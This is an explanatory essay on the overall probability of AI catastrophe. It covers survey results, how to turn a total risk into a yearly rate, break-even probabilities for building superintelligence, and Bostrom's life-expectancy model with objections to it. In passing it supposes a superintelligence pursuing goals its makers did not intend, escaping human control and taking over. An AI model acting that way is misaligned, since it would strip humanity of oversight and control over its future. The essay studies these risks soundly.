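# Decisions that depend on the overall probability of AI catastrophe

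## What the overall probability of AI catastrophe measures

In an AI catastrophe, AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The overall probability of AI catastrophe is a person's estimate of how likely this is, counting every way it could happen. People who follow the subject often call it P(doom), short for "probability of doom". Much of the concern is about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Such a system might pursue goals its makers did not intend, and people might be unable to stop it.

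In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%. The figure made headlines, including Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Harford (2026) wrote that the term "P(doom)" was suddenly mainstream and compared estimating it to making up a number because there are too many real considerations to hold in one's head. Other critics don't object to the number but doubt that it matters for action, since a decision depends on how much each option would change the probability.

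The overall probability of AI catastrophe is a degree of belief, not a frequency. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) gives the risk of death on a commercial flight as 1 in 30 million, a frequency that anyone can check against the record of flights and deaths. There is no such record of civilisations that built superintelligence. Someone who says 5% is as confident that a catastrophe will happen as they would be of drawing the one black ball from an urn of twenty. Two well-informed people can hold different figures without either having made an arithmetic mistake.

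A risk level is the probability of a particular outcome, on a particular path, over a particular period. People who quote a number such as "5%" often leave out at least one of these, so readers can't tell what claim they would be agreeing or disagreeing with.

### Which outcome, on which path, by when

Experts' estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe vary widely with the deadline and the assumed speed of AI progress. In the newest expert survey, run in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within a five-year period. Respondents answered for slow progress, where AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, where it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median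 estimates (half the experts answered higher, half lower) for slow progress were 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. For rapid progress they were 1%, 5% and 10%. The highest of these estimates is 125 times the lowest, even though the same panel gave both for the same outcome.

Changing the outcome changes the probability even more. The same panel gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* used a similarly low bar. Its 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. "Catastrophic" could mean over a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or something as intangible as the collapse of democratic norms, so a bad enough series of cyberattacks would qualify. The MIT experts may be more worried than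 the institute's, but most of the gap probably comes from the different definitions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold, the death of 10% of humanity, differs from the definition of an AI catastrophe. A disaster that killed 15% of humanity would meet the threshold even if the rest recovered and humanity kept its future, while a permanent AI takeover that killed no one would be an AI catastrophe but would not meet it. The choice of outcome can also change the probability a hundredfold. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that in a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong track records gave a 0.01% chance of AI killing 10% of humanity by 2030 and a 0.0001% chance of AI-caused extinction.

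Well-known individuals' figures are less clearly defined. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave 10–25% for the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio gave 20% for AI that "turns out catastrophic"; *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes both. Neither phrase means extinction, and it is unclear whether either means permanent loss of control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists such figures in one column, from below 0.01% for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, though it notes that the people listed don't share a definition of doom. Some of the spread would surely remain if they did, but the list doesn't show how much.

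The path matters because many estimates are conditional: they give the risk if superintelligence, or something near it, gets built. To turn conditional estimates into an overall one, multiply each by the probability of its condition and add. Someone who gave rapid progress one chance in four, and treated everything else as slow, could take the institute's figures for 2100 and get

$$0.25 \times 10\% + 0.75 \times 2\% = 4\%.$$

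That person can give both "10%" and "4%" without contradiction. The 10% figure is for someone deciding whether to build the system, and the 4% figure is for someone asking how worried to be about the century.

The probability of catastrophe also depends on policy, which people forget more often. The MIT experts answered twice, once for a world where governments and companies add no new AI safeguards and once for a world where they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. With those efforts, the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to 5. An estimate with no stated condition includes the forecaster's guess about policy. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents doubted that a catastrophe would reach the 10% death toll because they expected earlier warning events to trigger protective rules. Using a low estimate that assumes such rules to argue against making them would be circular.

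*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) took the opposite approach and told respondents to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded". The median answer was in the 40–60% range before the event and 60–80% after it. The respondents were 89 people who chose to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so their answers are little evidence of what other people think. The assumption may also have raised the medians.

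The probability of catastrophe depends on the period it covers. The probability that one happens by 2100, for example, can't be higher than the probability that one ever happens. Hubinger's figure covers ten years, and someone who believed it would normally give a higher figure for the whole century. An estimate of 10% for the century therefore agrees with it less than it appears to.

### What the surveys found

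The most cited human survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), polled 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In October 2023, it asked 1,321 of them how likely it was that advances in AI would one day cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

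The mean is so much higher than the median because a minority gave very large numbers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Which average to quote depends on the purpose. The median describes the typical researcher's answer. Someone who had no idea which researchers to trust, and gave each answer equal weight, would arrive at the mean, which is three times the median.

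Grace and colleagues randomly assigned the other respondents one of two variants. One group got the same question with "within the next 100 years" added, and the median stayed at 5%. The other group gave the probability that human *inability to control* future AI systems causes the same outcome, and the median was 10%. These medians are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is one way for AI advances to cause extinction or disempowerment and so cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Since the questions were assigned at random, the wording probably caused the inconsistency. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine.

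Nearly all respondents were also asked to suppose that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They gave the worst outcome a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. If anything, one would expect higher figures than on the unconditional question, since respondents could assume that powerful AI would exist. Having to assign probabilities to four other outcomes may have lowered their answers.

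One complaint about the survey is that worried researchers were more likely to reply, given that only about 15% of those contacted did. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, gives a decent answer in its *FAQ*, which says that the invitation did not mention risk and that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else. The other complaint is that the 5% does not separate literal extinction from disempowerment. AI Impacts concedes that nobody knows how much of the figure is each, and that there is some evidence the extinction share is low. Press accounts that shorten the result to "a 5% chance of extinction" therefore claim more than the researchers did.

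The tournament of 2022 is the other standard reference. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes two kinds of participant, specialists in fields relevant to human survival and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on questions that resolve within a few years. Grace and colleagues give the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 as 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI specialists, about eight times as much. Both groups had relevant expertise, the specialists in the technology and the superforecasters in forecasting, but nobody has a record on questions about 2100.

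| Source | When | Who answered | Outcome and conditions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | AI experts on a standing panel | AI directly causes the deaths of over 10% of people within five years; by 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid progress) |
| Kestin and Soares | March 2026 | 89 people at a public talk | Extinction or severe disempowerment; companies "largely unimpeded"; no date | Median 40–60% before, 60–80% after |
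| MIT | Late 2025 | 272 AI experts | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or comparable harm; by 2030; for each of 24 risks | Above 10% for 18 risks; for 5 with new safeguards |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment; no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 661 AI researchers | The same, through inability to control AI | Median 10% |
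| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 655 AI researchers | The same as the first question, within 100 years | Median 5% |
| Forecasting tournament | June–October 2022 | 88 superforecasters; AI specialists from a group of 59 experts | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% (superforecasters), 3% (specialists) |

In November 2026, Kauk also asked 241 language models the 2023 question. Their median answer was 10%, and their answers varied far less than the researchers' did. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating their training data, including published polls, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. It would therefore be a mistake to count them as 241 more experts.

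### Points, proportions and people

The risk reduction from an action is the difference between two risk levels, measured in percentage points. A fall from 10% to 8% is a reduction of two percentage points, and also a proportional reduction of one fifth. The two measures are easy to confuse when the numbers are small. The mathematician Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That is correct if 0.1% means 0.1 percentage points, since a thousandth of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive is 8.2 million. If it meant a thousandth of an existing risk of 10%, the risk would fall only to 9.99% and the expected number of lives saved would be 820,000.

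If $P$ is the risk level and $r$ is the proportional reduction, the risk reduction is $P \times r$. Noetel describes a survey in which 80% of Australians would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%. That is a proportional reduction of 90% and a risk reduction of 4.5 percentage points. If the starting risk were 0.5%, the same proportional reduction would lower it by only 0.45 percentage points.

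Gowers's eight million are all people who exist now. On a person-affecting view, only the interests of people who already exist count, so extinction tomorrow would be bad because some eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives. On an impersonal view, the welfare of possible future people counts too, so the same extinction would also be bad because those future people would never live. The probability of catastrophe is the same on both views, but the size of the loss differs, possibly by a very large factor.

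### From a total to a yearly risk

Other dangers usually come as yearly rates, and to compare AI with them one needs a hazard rate, the probability per year that a death or a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If one person in a hundred who reaches a certain age dies within the year, the hazard rate at that age is 1%. With a constant hazard rate $h$, the chance of getting through $T$ years is $(1-h)^T$, so the total risk $P$ and the yearly one are related by

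$$P = 1-(1-h)^T, \qquad h = 1-(1-P)^{1/T}.$$

A risk of 5% over 75 years, roughly the span from now to 2100, gives $h = 1 - 0.95^{1/75}$, or about 0.07% a year. Dividing 5% by 75 gives nearly the same answer, but division understates the yearly rate for large risks. A 50% risk over 75 years is 0.92% a year, while division would give 0.67%. Hubinger's figure, taken as exactly 10% over ten years, is about 1.05% a year, roughly fifteen times the yearly rate for the 5% risk.

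A constant hazard rate is probably not a very good approximation for AI, since the danger may be concentrated in the years when the most capable systems first appear. The Forecasting Research Institute's median forecasts for rapid progress allow a rough check. A rise from 1% by 2030 to 5% by 2050 implies a hazard rate of about 0.21% a year, nearly twice the roughly 0.11% implied by a rise from 5% by 2050 to 10% by 2100.

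## When a decision turns on the level of risk and when it does not

The probability of AI catastrophe matters to a decision if the best option depends on where the probability falls within its credible range. Suppose it could be anywhere from 1% to 50%. If one option is better throughout that range, a more precise estimate won't change the decision, even though the uncertainty is large. If the better option changes at 10%, a more precise estimate might.

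The better option changes at the break-even probability, the level of risk at which two options are equally good. *High level overview on how to go about estimating p(doom)*, by a doctoral researcher on a project to model AI risk, recommends working out these cut-offs before estimating anything. For example, if the right trade-offs were the same at any risk between 10% and 90%, and every plausible estimate fell within that range, the analysis could stop. The researcher admits that deciding where the cut-offs lie is the hard part.

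In the UK Treasury's manual for appraising spending, *The Green Book 2026* (2026), civil servants are asked to calculate "switching values", meaning how far a key assumption would have to move before the preferred option stopped being value for money. A break-even probability is a switching value for the risk level.

Whether P(doom) matters depends on both the estimates and the decision. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast for extinction from AI was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI specialists. These forecasts lead to the same choice if the break-even probability is 20%, but to different choices if it is 1%.

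### Building or not building

Suppose humanity has to choose between building superintelligence and never building it. Let $G$ be the value of the future if people build it and it goes well, $S$ the value if they don't build it, and $D$ the value if they build it and a catastrophe follows, with $G$ the best of the three and $D$ the worst. If $p$ is the probability of catastrophe given that they build, the expected value of building is $(1-p)G + pD$. Building is the better option when

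$$(1-p)G + pD > S,$$

which rearranges to $G - S > p(G - D)$, and so to

$$p < \frac{G-S}{G-D}.$$

If success is worth 3, no AI is worth 1 and catastrophe is worth 0, building AI breaks even when the probability of catastrophe is $(3-1)/(3-0)$, or two thirds. At a risk of 60%, building is worth $0.4 \times 3 = 1.2$, which is more than the 1 from not building. At 70%, it is worth 0.9, which is less.

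Two thirds is a high risk to accept, and it depends heavily on the assumption that success is worth three times as much as a world without AI. If success were worth 1.1, the break-even would be about 9%. If success were worth 3 but catastrophe were much worse, at −17, it would be 10%. The break-even depends only on the ratio of the gain from success, $G - S$, to the loss from catastrophe, $S - D$. In the two-thirds case, the builders risk losing one unit to gain two. Both the gain and the loss can be vastly larger on an impersonal view than on a person-affecting one, so an impersonal view could move the break-even in either direction. Models that measure the three values in years of life or in economic growth are meant to replace these invented numbers with real ones.

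Doctors have had the same algebra for decades. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the classic rule for a patient who may or may not have a disease: treat if the probability of disease is above

$$\frac{1}{1 + B/H},$$

where $B$ is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and $H$ is the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Now let the "treatment" be refraining from building superintelligence. It gains $S - D$ if the AI would have been catastrophic and costs $G - S$ if it would have gone well. Putting these in for $B$ and $H$ gives $(G-S)/(G-D)$ again. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, few doctors use the rule, because its thresholds tend to look implausible next to the ones they act on. Anyone who balks at two thirds is in a similar position, and could conclude either that the values are wrong or that expected value is the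 wrong way to decide.

The formula is also easy to misapply. $p$ has to be the estimate conditional on building, not the overall one. $S$ has to reflect what would happen if the builders held back, which may include a rival building superintelligence anyway. The formula compares only two options, whereas real decision-makers could also wait and build later.

Sometimes a decision depends more on how the decision-maker values the outcomes than on the level of risk. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models a state tempted to break an international agreement on AI. If the state values winning the AI race 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, it needs about a 75% chance of winning for breaking the agreement to be worthwhile. Halving the risk to 5% lowers the required chance only to about 70%. If the state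 valued winning twice as much as keeping the agreement, however, the risk would have to be about 33% for the required chance to stay at 75%.

### Small safety projects

Most decisions about AI safety are smaller than whether to build superintelligence. Suppose a project lowers the risk level by an amount $\Delta$, and let $V = G - D$ be how much better success is than catastrophe. The expected benefit is $\Delta \times V$. If the project removes a fixed number of percentage points, the starting risk $P$ drops out. If it removes a fixed share $r$ of whatever risk there is, then $\Delta = P \times r$ and the benefit is

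$$P \times r \times V,$$

so twice the risk means twice the benefit.

Counting only the 8.2 billion people now alive, a project that lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points saves 82,000 lives in expectation, whether the risk starts at 2% or at 50%. A project that removes one ten-thousandth of the existing risk saves 16,400 lives in expectation at a starting risk of 2% and 410,000 at 50%. If the same money could save 100,000 lives some other way, the first project is never the better use of it, and the second is better only when the risk is above about 12%. A funder therefore needs an estimate of the risk level to judge the second project but not the first.

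In medicine the fixed share is the usual assumption. Djulbegovic and colleagues take it that most treatments remove about the same proportion of a risk whether the patient's risk is high or low. A treatment is then worth giving if the patient's risk without it is above

$$\frac{\text{harm of treatment}}{\text{proportional reduction}}.$$

Suppose a blood thinner prevents 80% of repeat clots but causes an equally serious bleed in 4% of patients. It is worth taking if the risk of another clot is above 5%. In the first months after a clot, the risk is so high that nearly everyone should take blood thinners, and a more precise estimate wouldn't change the decision. Later the risk drops, and whether to continue the same drug depends on the estimate.

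It is less obvious which assumption fits AI safety work. An inspection regime that catches one dangerous system in ten might remove a fixed share of the risk. Closing one route to catastrophe looks more like removing a fixed number of percentage points, but the benefit can shrink as the risk from other routes grows. Suppose a project closes a route with a 10% chance of causing catastrophe. If there is no other route, the project removes ten percentage points of risk. If an independent second route has a 90% chance, the total risk falls only from 91% to 90%, because the second route still causes a catastrophe in 90% of the cases where the first would have.

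The benefit can fall with the risk level for a different reason, which the philosopher David Thorstad sets out in *High risk, low reward*. Suppose humanity faces the same risk of extinction, $r$, in every century, and each century it survives is worth $v$. Getting through the present century is then worth $v/r$ in expectation, counting the centuries that may follow. A project that removes a share $f$ of this century's risk raises the chance of getting through by $f \times r$, so its value is

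$$f r \times \frac{v}{r} = f v,$$

and the risk level cancels. Halving a 20% risk is worth the same as halving a 2% risk. A project that removes a fixed number of points is worth a hundred times *less* at a risk of 20% than at 0.2%, since the future it protects is likely to be so much shorter.

Thorstad's result depends on the risk persisting. If the risk is high now but will fall to almost nothing once humanity gets through the arrival of superintelligence, then $V$ is roughly the same whatever the present risk, and the simpler formulas hold. Thorstad thinks the evidence for such a fall is weak. On the person-affecting view, whether the risk falls later hardly matters, because few people now alive would see the later centuries.

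### Whether anything above 1% is enough

The blogger harsimony makes the best-known case against refining the number in *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*. Even a 1% chance of existential catastrophe from AI this century (extinction, or permanent ruin of humanity's prospects), harsimony argues, would make AI the most important existential risk, because nuclear war, pandemics and the rest each seem to be below 1%. Priorities would therefore change little if the figure were anywhere between 1% and 99%. The figure shouldn't much affect which safety projects people choose either, since they need to try as many things as possible, and quickly. harsimony challenges readers to name a project they would fund if the probability were 90–99% but exclude if it were 1–10%.

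AI is plausibly a larger extinction risk than nuclear war or biological causes. The forecasts in *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth* put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 1.5% from AI, 0.3% from nuclear war and 0.05% from biological causes. But a commenter, Dagon, pointed out that people disagree even on the order of magnitude of the AI risk. Dagon added that the largest risk isn't necessarily the best one to work on, because one has to multiply the size of a risk by how much one can change it. Another commenter, harsimony, agreed with the multiplication but still held that an AI risk above 1% is enough to make AI the most important existential risk.

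Carl Shulman, who works on prioritization, replied that "robust broadly credible values" for the probability would be worth more to him than billions of dollars for risk reduction, partly because people use such forecasts to set budgets. If safety projects remove a fixed share of the risk, doubling the risk doubles the benefit of every project and leaves their order unchanged. The level of risk would then not affect which safety project to fund first, as harsimony argues, but it would affect how many to fund, as Shulman argues. The best amount to spend could vary a lot. In simulations by the economist Charles Jones, reported in Stanford GSB (2026), it averaged slightly over 8% of GDP but was zero in about a third of cases, either because the risk was negligible or because spending did nothing to reduce it.

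Shulman's other reason is that the level can determine whether an intervention helps or does harm. He gives the example of racing to build AI before someone worse does. Suppose that speeding up a careful developer lowers the chance of a tyrant getting there first by three percentage points, but raises the risk of an accidental catastrophe by a fifth of its starting level. If the two outcomes are equally bad, speeding up helps when the accident risk starts below 15% and does harm when it starts above. Shulman also quotes Holden Karnofsky's *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (2022), which makes a related point about how hard it is to align AI, i.e. to make it pursue the goals its makers intend. If alignment is very hard, Karnofsky writes, funders could pay for efforts to persuade people to coordinate. If it isn't, they could pay to speed up the countries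 and companies most likely to use AI wisely. If the estimate of difficulty is wrong, at least one of those is probably a mistake.

harsimony answered that a probability above 1% is enough to settle the signs as well, because in a perfect world even a 1% chance of extinction would make everyone very cautious. The formula for building or not building shows how much this assumes. For the break-even to be as low as 1%, the loss from catastrophe has to be 99 times the gain from success. Some people do value the outcomes that way, particularly if they think humanity could have nearly all the benefits later at less risk. With values of 3, 1 and 0, though, one should build at 1% and refuse at 90%.

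harsimony's answer also contains an arithmetic error. It has the expected value of the future growing tenfold both when the risk falls from 10% to 1% and when it falls from 99% to 90%. Both changes add nine percentage points to the chance of survival, but the first raises it from 90% to 99%, a factor of 1.1, and the second from 1% to 10%, a factor of ten. What falls by a factor of ten in the first case is the risk. Since nine points of survival are worth $0.09V$ wherever they start, harsimony's conclusion that the starting level doesn't matter much is still correct for a project that removes nine points. It fails for a project that removes nine tenths of the risk, which would take 10% down to 1% but 99% down to 9.9%.

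Shulman didn't say where any of the signs change. *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*, a later forum post about the exchange, criticizes this omission and calls for statements of the form "below 2%, race; above 10%, don't", with illustrative numbers. The post also notes that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised his estimate from about 5% to over 10% with no obvious change in his recommendations. By the general test, that revision mattered only if some decision's break-even point lay between the two estimates.

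### Probabilities that depend on what people do

Eliezer Yudkowsky is much more worried about AI than most researchers, but he wants people to stop exchanging P(doom) figures. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces his objections. The most relevant to decisions is that "you want action-conditional doom", meaning the probability of catastrophe given a particular course of action. An overall probability is an average of these, weighted by how likely each course of action is, so different beliefs can produce the same figure. Suppose two people both give 30%. One thinks the risk is 30% with or without an international treaty. The other thinks it is 50% without a treaty and 10% with one, and that a treaty is as likely as not. The first has no reason to support the treaty on grounds of AI risk, while the second thinks it would cut the risk by 40 percentage points.

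*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives estimates in the form Yudkowsky wants. Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, which has the most support from governments and companies, and at 75% under Plan E, where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. A decision-maker can use these estimates to calculate the difference in risk between the two plans, which a single average would not allow.

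Yudkowsky is right about this, but each of Greenblatt's figures is still a risk level. The $p$ in the formula for building or not building is also an action-conditional probability, and that decision depends on how high it is. Yudkowsky's objection also matters more for some decision-makers than for others. A government that could bring about a treaty might change the risk by many percentage points, so an overall figure that already includes a guess about its behaviour is of little use to it. A donor with a few thousand dollars changes the risk so little that the overall and action-conditional probabilities are practically equal.

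His other complaints are mostly about how people produce and use the number. He says that people who give the same figure may have wildly different models of what will happen, that few have the training to state such a figure meaningfully, and that people use it socially like an astrological sign. He also thinks that intuitions about AI are at best rough log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't), which people may distort by forcing them into a percentage. These are all reasons to widen the credible range, which makes a break-even more likely to fall inside it. They don't show that the choice is insensitive to the risk level.

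Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction, which has the advantage of making them name an action. But one commenter on the post wondered whether he meant a policy that leaves a 50%, 10%, 1% or 0% chance of extinction, since no policy makes it impossible. Someone who accepts a 10% risk of takeover could answer with Greenblatt's Plan A, but someone who insists on 1% would have to reject all five plans.

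## The break-even probability when the benefit is longer life

In February 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on safety at OpenAI, said he might accept a probability of existential catastrophe as high as 0.02 in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He called the highest probability he would accept his "Faust parameter". In *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson (2023) gave "curiosity and wonder" as a large part of his reason for wanting systems like GPT to exist.

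A Faust parameter is a personal break-even probability. By the formula for building or not building, a break-even probability of 2% means the loss from catastrophe is 49 times the gain from success. Someone who wanted the answers more, or minded the catastrophe less, would have a higher Faust parameter.

Some readers took the 0.02 for Aaronson's estimate of the risk. In a follow-up, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he said he had never claimed that, but then gave a similar estimate of about 2% for the probability that the generative AI race would play a central causal role in human extinction. So the risk he expected was about the most he would accept. He still favoured proceeding "with extreme caution", and he thought the race was at least as likely to play a central role in saving humanity.

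### Forty years or 1,400

People might accept a much higher risk if the benefit were a much longer life. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom works out how much higher, taking the person-affecting view throughout. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, ordinary mortality, which kills about 170,000 people a day.

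Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, since life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Someone with a constant annual death rate $m$ can expect to live another $1/m$ years, which in this case is $1/0.0007$, or about 1,400 years.

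The launch kills everyone at once with probability $x$. It therefore raises life expectancy if

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x < 1-\frac{40}{1400} \approx 97\%.$$

At a risk of 90%, people would have an expected 140 years, three and a half times what they have now. At 98%, they would have 28 years, and launching would be a mistake even under these assumptions.

Bostrom's $x$ is the probability of extinction, a narrower outcome than AI catastrophe. He thinks people could tolerate an even higher probability of *misaligned* superintelligence, perhaps as high as 100%, because it might not kill everyone. That follows only if the survivors of a takeover would have long and reasonably good lives.

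The general version of the model allows life to get better as well as longer. Launching immediately beats never launching if

$$x < 1-\frac{q_0\,m_1}{q_1\,m_0}.$$

Here $m_0$ is the yearly hazard rate of death without superintelligence, and $m_1$ is the rate after a successful launch. The quality weights $q_0$ and $q_1$ measure how good a year of life is before and after the launch. A life without superintelligence is worth $q_0/m_0$, and a life after a successful launch is worth $q_1/m_1$. The fraction in the formula is the first value divided by the second. If it is small, people have little to lose compared with what they could gain, so the break-even probability is high.

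If superintelligence doesn't cure ageing and people live only 20 years longer, so that they have 60 years left instead of 40, the break-even probability falls to $1 - 40/60$, or one third. If all 60 years were also twice as good as present ones, it would rise to two thirds. In Jones's model of AI and economic growth, the acceptable risk is also much higher when AI lengthens life as well as raising incomes.

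Several readers objected that the 1,400-year life expectancy was arbitrary. Bostrom agreed, in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate the point. Raising it to a million years would only move the break-even from 97% to over 99.99%. Who gets the treatment matters much more. If one person in a hundred lived 1,400 years and everyone else still had 40, the average would be 53.6 years and the break-even would be 25%. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got it, as one commenter suggested, the break-even would be about 0.001%.

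### What discounting does to the 97%

Nearly all the gain in Bostrom's model comes centuries from now. Someone who cares less about the distant future than about the next few decades will therefore accept less risk. Economists represent this with a discount rate $r$, which shrinks the value of a year of life the further off it is. With a constant hazard rate $m$, the discounted value of a life is $1/(m+r)$ years instead of $1/m$. Launching now beats never launching if

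$$x < 1-\frac{m_1+r}{m_0+r}.$$

At a discount rate of 3% a year, 40 years of remaining life are worth $1/(0.025+0.03)$, or 18.2 years, and 1,400 years are worth $1/(0.0007+0.03)$, or 32.6. The break-even probability is then about 44%. Bostrom doesn't state this figure, but it follows from putting his inputs into the formula and agrees with his results. When he applies a 3% rate and assumes that safety research makes no progress, the best choice is to launch at once if the risk is 20% and never to launch if it is 50%.

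Discounting also caps the break-even probability. Unless life gets better too, the probability can't exceed $m_0/(m_0+r)$, however long people live after a successful launch. At a 3% discount rate, this cap is 45%. The table applies both formulas to some other cases.

| Case | Break-even, no discounting | Break-even, 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years without superintelligence, 1,400 with it | 97% | 44% |
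| The same, with life twice as good afterwards | 99% | 72% |
| 40 years without, 60 with | 33% | 15% |
| 40 years without, a million with | Over 99.9% | 45% |
| A person with 10 years left, 1,400 with | 99% | 76% |
| A person with 70 years left, 1,400 with | 95% | 31% |

So a choice that looks overwhelmingly good at a 50% risk without discounting reverses at a discount rate of 3%, which economists regard as ordinary. That rate may be too high for one's own life. It makes a year of life a century from now worth only a twentieth of a year today, and many people would deny that they will care so little about being alive then. At a rate of 1.5%, the break-even probability is 61%.

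The last two rows show why old and young people might disagree about launching even if they agreed about the risk. Bostrom makes the same point about people who are sick or poor, who have less to lose and less time to wait. He adds that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore tend to favour an earlier launch.

Even without discounting, there is reason to value the thousandth year of life less than the tenth. Bostrom remarks that few people would flip a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, even though the expected number of years is the same as if they declined. To account for this, he uses a curve from health economics in which the value of a life grows more slowly than its length, roughly as the length to the power of 0.74. Without discounting, the curve lowers the break-even probability only from 97% to 93%.

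That curve is probably too gentle. It implies that people would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years, and most would surely refuse even a much lower risk.

Bostrom calls a more extreme version the "full cup" view. It holds that dying before about seventy is bad but living far beyond seventy is not much better than reaching it, so 1,400 years are worth little more than a normal lifespan. If longer life added nothing and superintelligence only made people's remaining years twice as good, the break-even probability would be 50%. If it made those years 10% better, the break-even probability would be 9%.

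Bostrom thinks people who hold the full-cup view confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. In a study he cites, more than two thirds of hospital patients over 80 would give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is decent evidence that old people want to keep the time they have, but weaker evidence about how much risk a healthy 30-year-old should take for a chance of reaching 1,000.

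### Objections to the model

The model adds up years of life and ignores who gets them. Bostrom notes in passing that $x$ could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, killing 97% of people for certain to give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years counts as exactly as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone gets the long life. In every group of a hundred, the three survivors would live 4,200 years in total, slightly more than the 4,000 that all hundred would otherwise have had.

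The commenter who raised this under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expected nearly everyone to find the killing horrible, and argued that the gamble is worse. The 3% who survive the killing could have children and rebuild, whereas the gamble has a 97% chance of leaving nobody alive. By this argument, anyone who rejects the killing and cares even slightly about humanity's future should also reject the gamble.

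Bostrom replied that the model is only meant to show when life expectancy goes up, and that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading. He also suggested that killing a random subset of people may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that the killing would leave people with very unequal lives. The inequality weakens the comparison, since someone might prefer that everyone share the same fate. But if inequality matters, total years of life can't be the only test. Lowering the break-even probability wouldn't avoid the problem either. When the gain is only 20 years, the model gives equal value to leaving things as they are and to killing a third of humanity so that the rest can live 60 more years instead of 40.

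Another weakness is that the model treats death as the worst possible outcome. Some commenters worried about permanent servitude under an AI, or under the people who control it. If a failed launch were as bad as a successful one is good (worth minus 1,400 years), the break-even probability without discounting would fall to 49%. If one failure in ten were that bad and the rest were quick deaths, it would be 88%. How far this lowers the break-even depends on how likely such outcomes are, and the model includes no estimate of that.

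#### Now, never or later

The 97% is a comparison between now and never, but if safety research makes progress, people could also launch later at a lower risk.

Suppose the risk today is 50% and ten years of work would cut it to 10%. Without discounting, launching today gives each person an expected 700 years. Waiting gives them 990, even though about 22% of people would die of ordinary causes during those ten years. Both are far better than the 40 years from never launching, so launching today passes the go/no-go model's test, but it gives each person 290 fewer expected years than waiting. If people can wait ten years and launch at a 10% risk, launching today is better only if the risk today is below about 29%.

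Bostrom makes the same point himself, and his later models, which allow for waiting, often favour delays of months or a few years. The 97% figure is best read as an argument against giving up superintelligence permanently, not against building it later.

#### Longer lives by other means

The model also assumes that without superintelligence people will keep dying at the current rate. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that there are many other ways to pursue cures and that people who want cures should speed those up instead.

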